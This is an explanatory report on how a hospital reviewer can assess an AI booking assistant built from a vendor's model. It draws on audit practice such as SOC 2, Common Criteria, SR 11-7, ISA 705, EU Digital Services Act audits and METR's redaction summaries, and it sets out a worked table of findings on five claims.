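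### How other fields rely on parts they cannot open

Neither the hospital nor the integrator can inspect the language model. Accountants, security laboratories and banks have dealt with similar problems for years, and the hospital can borrow some of their methods.

An accountant's SOC 2 Type II report covers whether a service company's controls, such as its rules for who can see customers' data, worked over a period, often six months to a year. METR has a Type I certification, which does not cover this. A service company may leave a subcontractor out of its Type II report, but must then list the controls it assumes the subcontractor has. The report also lists controls that customers have to run themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

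The hospital can use both lists. If the integrator's SOC 2 report leaves out the model vendor, the reviewer can compare the controls it assumes the vendor has with those in the vendor's own report. If the integrator assumes that the vendor announces model changes, but the vendor's report contains no such control, the reviewer has found a gap even though both reports are clean. The hospital also has to confirm that it runs the controls on the customers' list.

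A SOC 2 auditor may also have sampled software changes and checked that each had a test record. This would support the hospital's claim about model changes, but only if the integrator treats a new model as a software change. The report would not show whether the tests were any good or whether the assistant gives safe advice.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a procedure for products built on a certified part. For example, one company may make the chip in a bank card while another writes the payment software. A laboratory tests the chip and prepares a report for whoever evaluates the finished card. The report describes the attacks the laboratory tried and the precautions the software must take, without revealing the chip's full design. The second evaluator checks that the software takes those precautions, then tests the chip and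 software together.

A similar report from a model's evaluator would help the hospital's reviewer a great deal. It could list the exact model version, its known weaknesses and the filters the integrator needs to add. But it would deserve less confidence than a chip report. A chip's hardware has a precise specification and stays the same after manufacture. A vendor can replace a model overnight, and nobody can list every message that a language model will handle badly. New instructions and tools can also change the model's behaviour so much that the second evaluator would have to repeat many of the tests.

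Guidance written for banks transfers best to reviewing an integrated AI system. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of the models that banks use, for instance to predict which borrowers will default. It told banks to validate their own use of a vendor's model even if they could not see its code. They were to get the vendor's test results and a statement of the model's limits, check whether the data used to develop the model resembled data on their own customers, compare the model's predictions with what later happened, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it.

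When a bank could not see the code, SR 11-7 suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and observing how the output changes. The hospital can do this by rewording a message about chest pain, or by changing only the patient's age. Benchmarking means comparing the model with an alternative, such as the clerks who make bookings now.

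SR 11-7 is less helpful on getting evidence from a reluctant vendor. A large bank can refuse to buy a model that its regulator might question, but one hospital has little influence over a model vendor. A language model also accepts far more varied inputs than a credit model with 30 numerical fields, so the hospital has to test many more variations. Still, the guidance's main principle applies directly to the hospital, which remains responsible for how it uses a product whose inner workings it cannot examine.

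### Did the integrator test every model change?

To check the hospital's fifth claim, the reviewer needs a list of model changes that doesn't come only from the integrator's test records. The model vendor's notices provide one list, and the version names in the hospital's traces provide another.

Suppose the integrator's release record for the past 90 days shows three model changes, each with a test report dated before the change went live, and the vendor's notices match. But the traces show a fourth model name in 212 requests, all on a single Sunday. An engineer explains that the vendor's main service was down, so the software automatically switched to a smaller model, which nobody had tested with the assistant.

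That is enough to reject the claim as worded, even if all 212 replies were fine. The integrator can easily fix the problem by testing the backup model in advance and repeating the tests whenever the model changes. The reviewer should also ask what else the software does automatically when a service fails.

The reviewer still has to find out whether the integrator's tests can detect a bad model. The best evidence would be a change that the integrator rejected, along with the test results behind the decision. If the integrator has never rejected one, the reviewer can ask an engineer to run the tests on a deliberately faulty version of the assistant, such as one that books every appointment for the person who logged in, even when a mother is booking for her daughter. If that version passes, the integrator may have tested every change without being able to catch this error.

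## Reporting what the review did and did not establish

The hospital's reviewer now has 3,000 test bookings without an error, notes on the search code and records of one bad night, but no separate test of the output filter. The hospital's managers want to know whether to use the assistant. Financial auditors often have to draw conclusions from similarly uneven evidence, and their standards include rules for what to do when some of it is missing.

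### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the British professional body ICAEW, explains the two levels of assurance that accountants distinguish. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though never zero, and state the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, they gather less evidence and say only that they found nothing to contradict the claim.

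After 300 test bookings with no wrong-patient errors, the hospital's reviewer could honestly write "we found nothing to suggest that more than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient", but not "fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient". An assistant that booked the wrong patient 1 time in 500 would still have a 55% chance of making no such errors in 300 bookings.

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives a clean opinion. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets out the three alternatives to a clean opinion. The auditor chooses among them based on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the effects could spread. Either problem must be material, which roughly means big enough to affect readers' decisions.

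| | Material, but limited in its effects | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence, and there may be an error | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns information that readers need to understand them.

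The missing filter test in the hospital's review affects one claim, so that claim needs a qualification. If the reviewer could not show that the test copy matched the live system, every result from the copy would be in doubt, and a disclaimer would be more appropriate.

The standard also covers restrictions that managers impose after an audit has begun. The auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws or, where that is impossible, disclaims an opinion. The report must give the reasons for any missing evidence. Even an auditor who disclaims an opinion must describe any other serious problems they know about.

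### The yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies similar ideas to integrated systems. Its Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. A large social network combines recommendation algorithms, advertising software, automated filters and human moderators, so its auditor faces many of the same problems as the hospital's reviewer.

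The auditor has much stronger rights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires companies to give auditors access to all necessary data, and to IT systems, test environments, staff, premises and relevant subcontractors. For each legal duty, the auditor reaches a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion with reasonable assurance. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

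KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, counted the results in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The 2024 totals below are converted from its percentages.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
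| Negative conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18 negative reports for the first year, probably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion.

The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing services, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same result as a platform that fails ten. Auditors also treated similar situations differently. In 2025, X had no negative conclusion on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

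The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. KPMG's percentages for positive, positive with comments and negative conclusions add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The negative share could therefore fall if auditors stopped giving conclusions on duties that platforms had failed.

### Why auditors reached no conclusion

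Companies rarely caused the gaps by refusing access. Holznagel (*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025) found that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, although EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with those duties and might have contrary evidence.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) traces this practice to guidance from an industry group that includes several large accounting firms. In the first year, four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received disclaimers on their duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate.

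X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. It also lacked access to a separate assessment of risks from X's use of data, which X said it had carried out but did not produce. FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, so it gave no conclusion on the duty to keep them. In 2025, auditors of the online shop Zalando cited insufficient evidence for the duties on which they could not reach a conclusion.

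The gap most relevant to AI is that EY, in its report on YouTube, declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended, but that is a reason to test them. The auditors had a legal right to access the systems and test environments, so access alone doesn't guarantee a conclusion.

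These audits will soon cover a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish, so the first report should be due around the end of 2027.

### How METR reports redactions

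A financial auditor's disclaimer concerns evidence the auditor did not see. METR's recent reports also deal with evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Readers need to know about both gaps, because a reviewer who has not seen all the evidence may be wrong, and readers cannot check a conclusion that rests on unpublished evidence.

METR puts a short redaction summary at the start of a report. In its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, the summary accompanies a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Apart from these redactions, METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

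METR also applies something like a materiality threshold. In its pilot with four developers, it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. This is reasonable, but METR sets the threshold itself and acknowledges that the judgement is subjective.

A redaction summary also does not cover what a company left out of its own documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and states plainly that whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence was outside the scope of METR's review.

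### What the report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report follow a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the company. For an integrated system, readers need five further details to judge how far they can rely on the findings:

- **Access:** what the reviewer asked for, what they got, and who refused the rest. A list of only what they got makes every review look complete.
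- **Versions:** the model version, prompt, search code and filter settings, with the dates of each test.
- **Time:** the number of days with working access. A four-week contract with two weeks of login problems is a two-week review.
- **Payment:** who paid, what the vendor supplied free, and any other business between them, including work that the reviewer hopes to win.
- **Rights over the text:** who saw the draft, whether they could change, delay or block it, and what they changed.

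The DSA rules add a useful requirement that the audit report include the contract between the company and its auditor as an annex. Holznagel learned from the annex to Facebook's report that EY had agreed not to give opinions on what the law means. Without the annex, readers might have assumed that EY had independently decided what each duty required. The rules also make auditors justify the size of every sample.

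The public version can be shorter than the one the hospital's managers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Both versions should contain the same findings and the same list of missing evidence.

### The findings on the hospital's five claims

Suppose the integrator provided the test copy and the search code but refused to let the reviewer insert drafts before the filter. The reviewer's findings would be these:

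| Claim | Finding | Evidence | Missing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient | Supported for the main model | 3,000 varied test bookings without an error, on a copy whose drafts matched the live system's | A test copy running the backup model |
| The assistant never shows one patient's record to another | Supported, except for possible leaks at the model vendor | Search code that opens only the logged-in patient's file; five days of hostile tests without a leak | Any evidence of how the model vendor keeps patients' requests apart |
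| The filter and the nurse together stop at least 95% of unsafe drafts | Not assessable | Nurses stopped 51 of 59 planted drafts | A way to send drafts through the filter |
| A nurse sees every emergency message within ten minutes | Rejected | A patient with chest pain waited 41 minutes | None needed to reject it |
| The integrator tests model changes before use | Rejected | An untested backup model handled 212 requests on one Sunday | None needed to reject it |

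The fifth finding limits the first. At six model calls per booking, the 212 requests to the backup model could represent about 35 of the roughly 18,000 bookings made in 90 days. If all 35 were wrong, those errors alone would raise the overall error rate to about 1 in 500. A clerk could check them in an afternoon, but even if all 35 were correct, that would be consistent with an error rate of up to 8% for the backup model. The reviewer therefore restricts the first finding to the main model and recommends that a clerk check every booking whenever the backup takes over.

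For the claim about unsafe drafts, the reviewer looked for another way to get the evidence, as a financial auditor would. The hospital controls the nurses' screen, so it could plant the 59 drafts there without the integrator's help. If the nurses had stopped all 59, the claim would have been supported whatever the filter did. They missed eight, and a test with 59 drafts allows no misses, so the claim would be supported only if the filter caught all eight.

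The reviewer can now ask the integrator to run those eight drafts through the filter while the reviewer watches, a much smaller request than general access to the filter. If the filter misses even one draft, this test doesn't support the claim, but the reviewer would need more drafts to reject it.

The report gives no overall grade, because under the DSA's rule it would be "negative", which would not help the managers decide whether to use the assistant for bookings. The reviewer instead recommends using it for bookings on the main model, having nurses write any medical advice themselves until someone has tested the filter, and assigning a named person to check the queue for handwritten replies every night. For each finding, the reviewer also lists the changes that would mean it no longer applies.

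### How such reports mislead

The integrator might put "independently reviewed by a hospital" on its website, which would be true but would omit that two of the five claims failed and that the reviewer could not assess a third. IAASA's standard for financial auditors addresses a similar problem. Auditors who reject the accounts as a whole, or disclaim an opinion on them, may not give a clean opinion on one part in the same report. A review organised by claim has no overall opinion to contradict, but the hospital can require anyone who quotes one finding to publish all five. A buyer who sees a general statement of approval should look for the list of claims and check whether it includes the one that matters to them.

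A company can also pass a test by setting the standard itself. Holznagel reports that Facebook defined acting "without undue delay" on certain complaints as acting within 72 hours, and that EY used such definitions without questioning them. A reviewer should tell readers who set each threshold. The hospital's reviewer and the integrator agreed on the wording of the claims, so the reviewer should report which limits the hospital chose and whether the integrator asked for looser ones.

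Auditors may check paperwork when readers care about results. According to Albert, most first-year DSA auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) similarly warn that the latest reports don't address whether companies keep users safe. Verbs such as "inspected" and "documented" often indicate a check of paperwork. A report on results should give the number of attempts and failures.

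Those numbers matter because a genuine test may cover very few cases. EY described inspecting "a submission" through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirming that the sender got a receipt. If EY inspected only one submission, that success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

Averages can hide poor results on the duties that matter most. In KPMG's count for 2025, every service got a positive conclusion on having a contact point for authorities, but only 32% got a comment-free positive conclusion on identifying and assessing systemic risks. A platform's overall percentage gives both duties equal weight.

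Finally, a later report can omit an earlier report's findings. After FTI's audit found failures, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Someone who read only BDO's report would not learn of those failures. Buyers should ask for earlier reports and an explanation of any change of reviewer.

### Do routine disclaimers make reviews useless?

A buyer might reasonably object that a report full of "not assessable" findings doesn't help them decide whether to buy. Reviewers have an incentive to write such reports, because nobody can prove a disclaimer wrong. Albert suggests that DSA auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them, and argues that they withheld judgment exactly where scrutiny was most needed.

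Later events support Albert. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports. EY had disclaimed an opinion on that duty in the first audit, so the audit's readers got no warning. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

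But an auditor who guesses would be worse, because a buyer may rely on the guess. A clear negative finding doesn't guarantee action either. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and that the company again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

The better remedy is to make disclaimers harder to write by requiring the reviewer to name the missing evidence, say who has it, and describe what else they tried. EY's disclaimers on Facebook would not meet this requirement, since Meta had withheld nothing and FTI had shown at X that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation. The hospital's finding on the filter would meet it, because it identifies eight drafts and the company that could test them.

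A disclaimer should also have a practical consequence. Until the integrator runs the eight drafts, nurses write all medical advice by hand, and the hospital doesn't pay for that part of the product. The integrator then has a reason to supply the evidence, and the managers know what they can safely use in the meantime.
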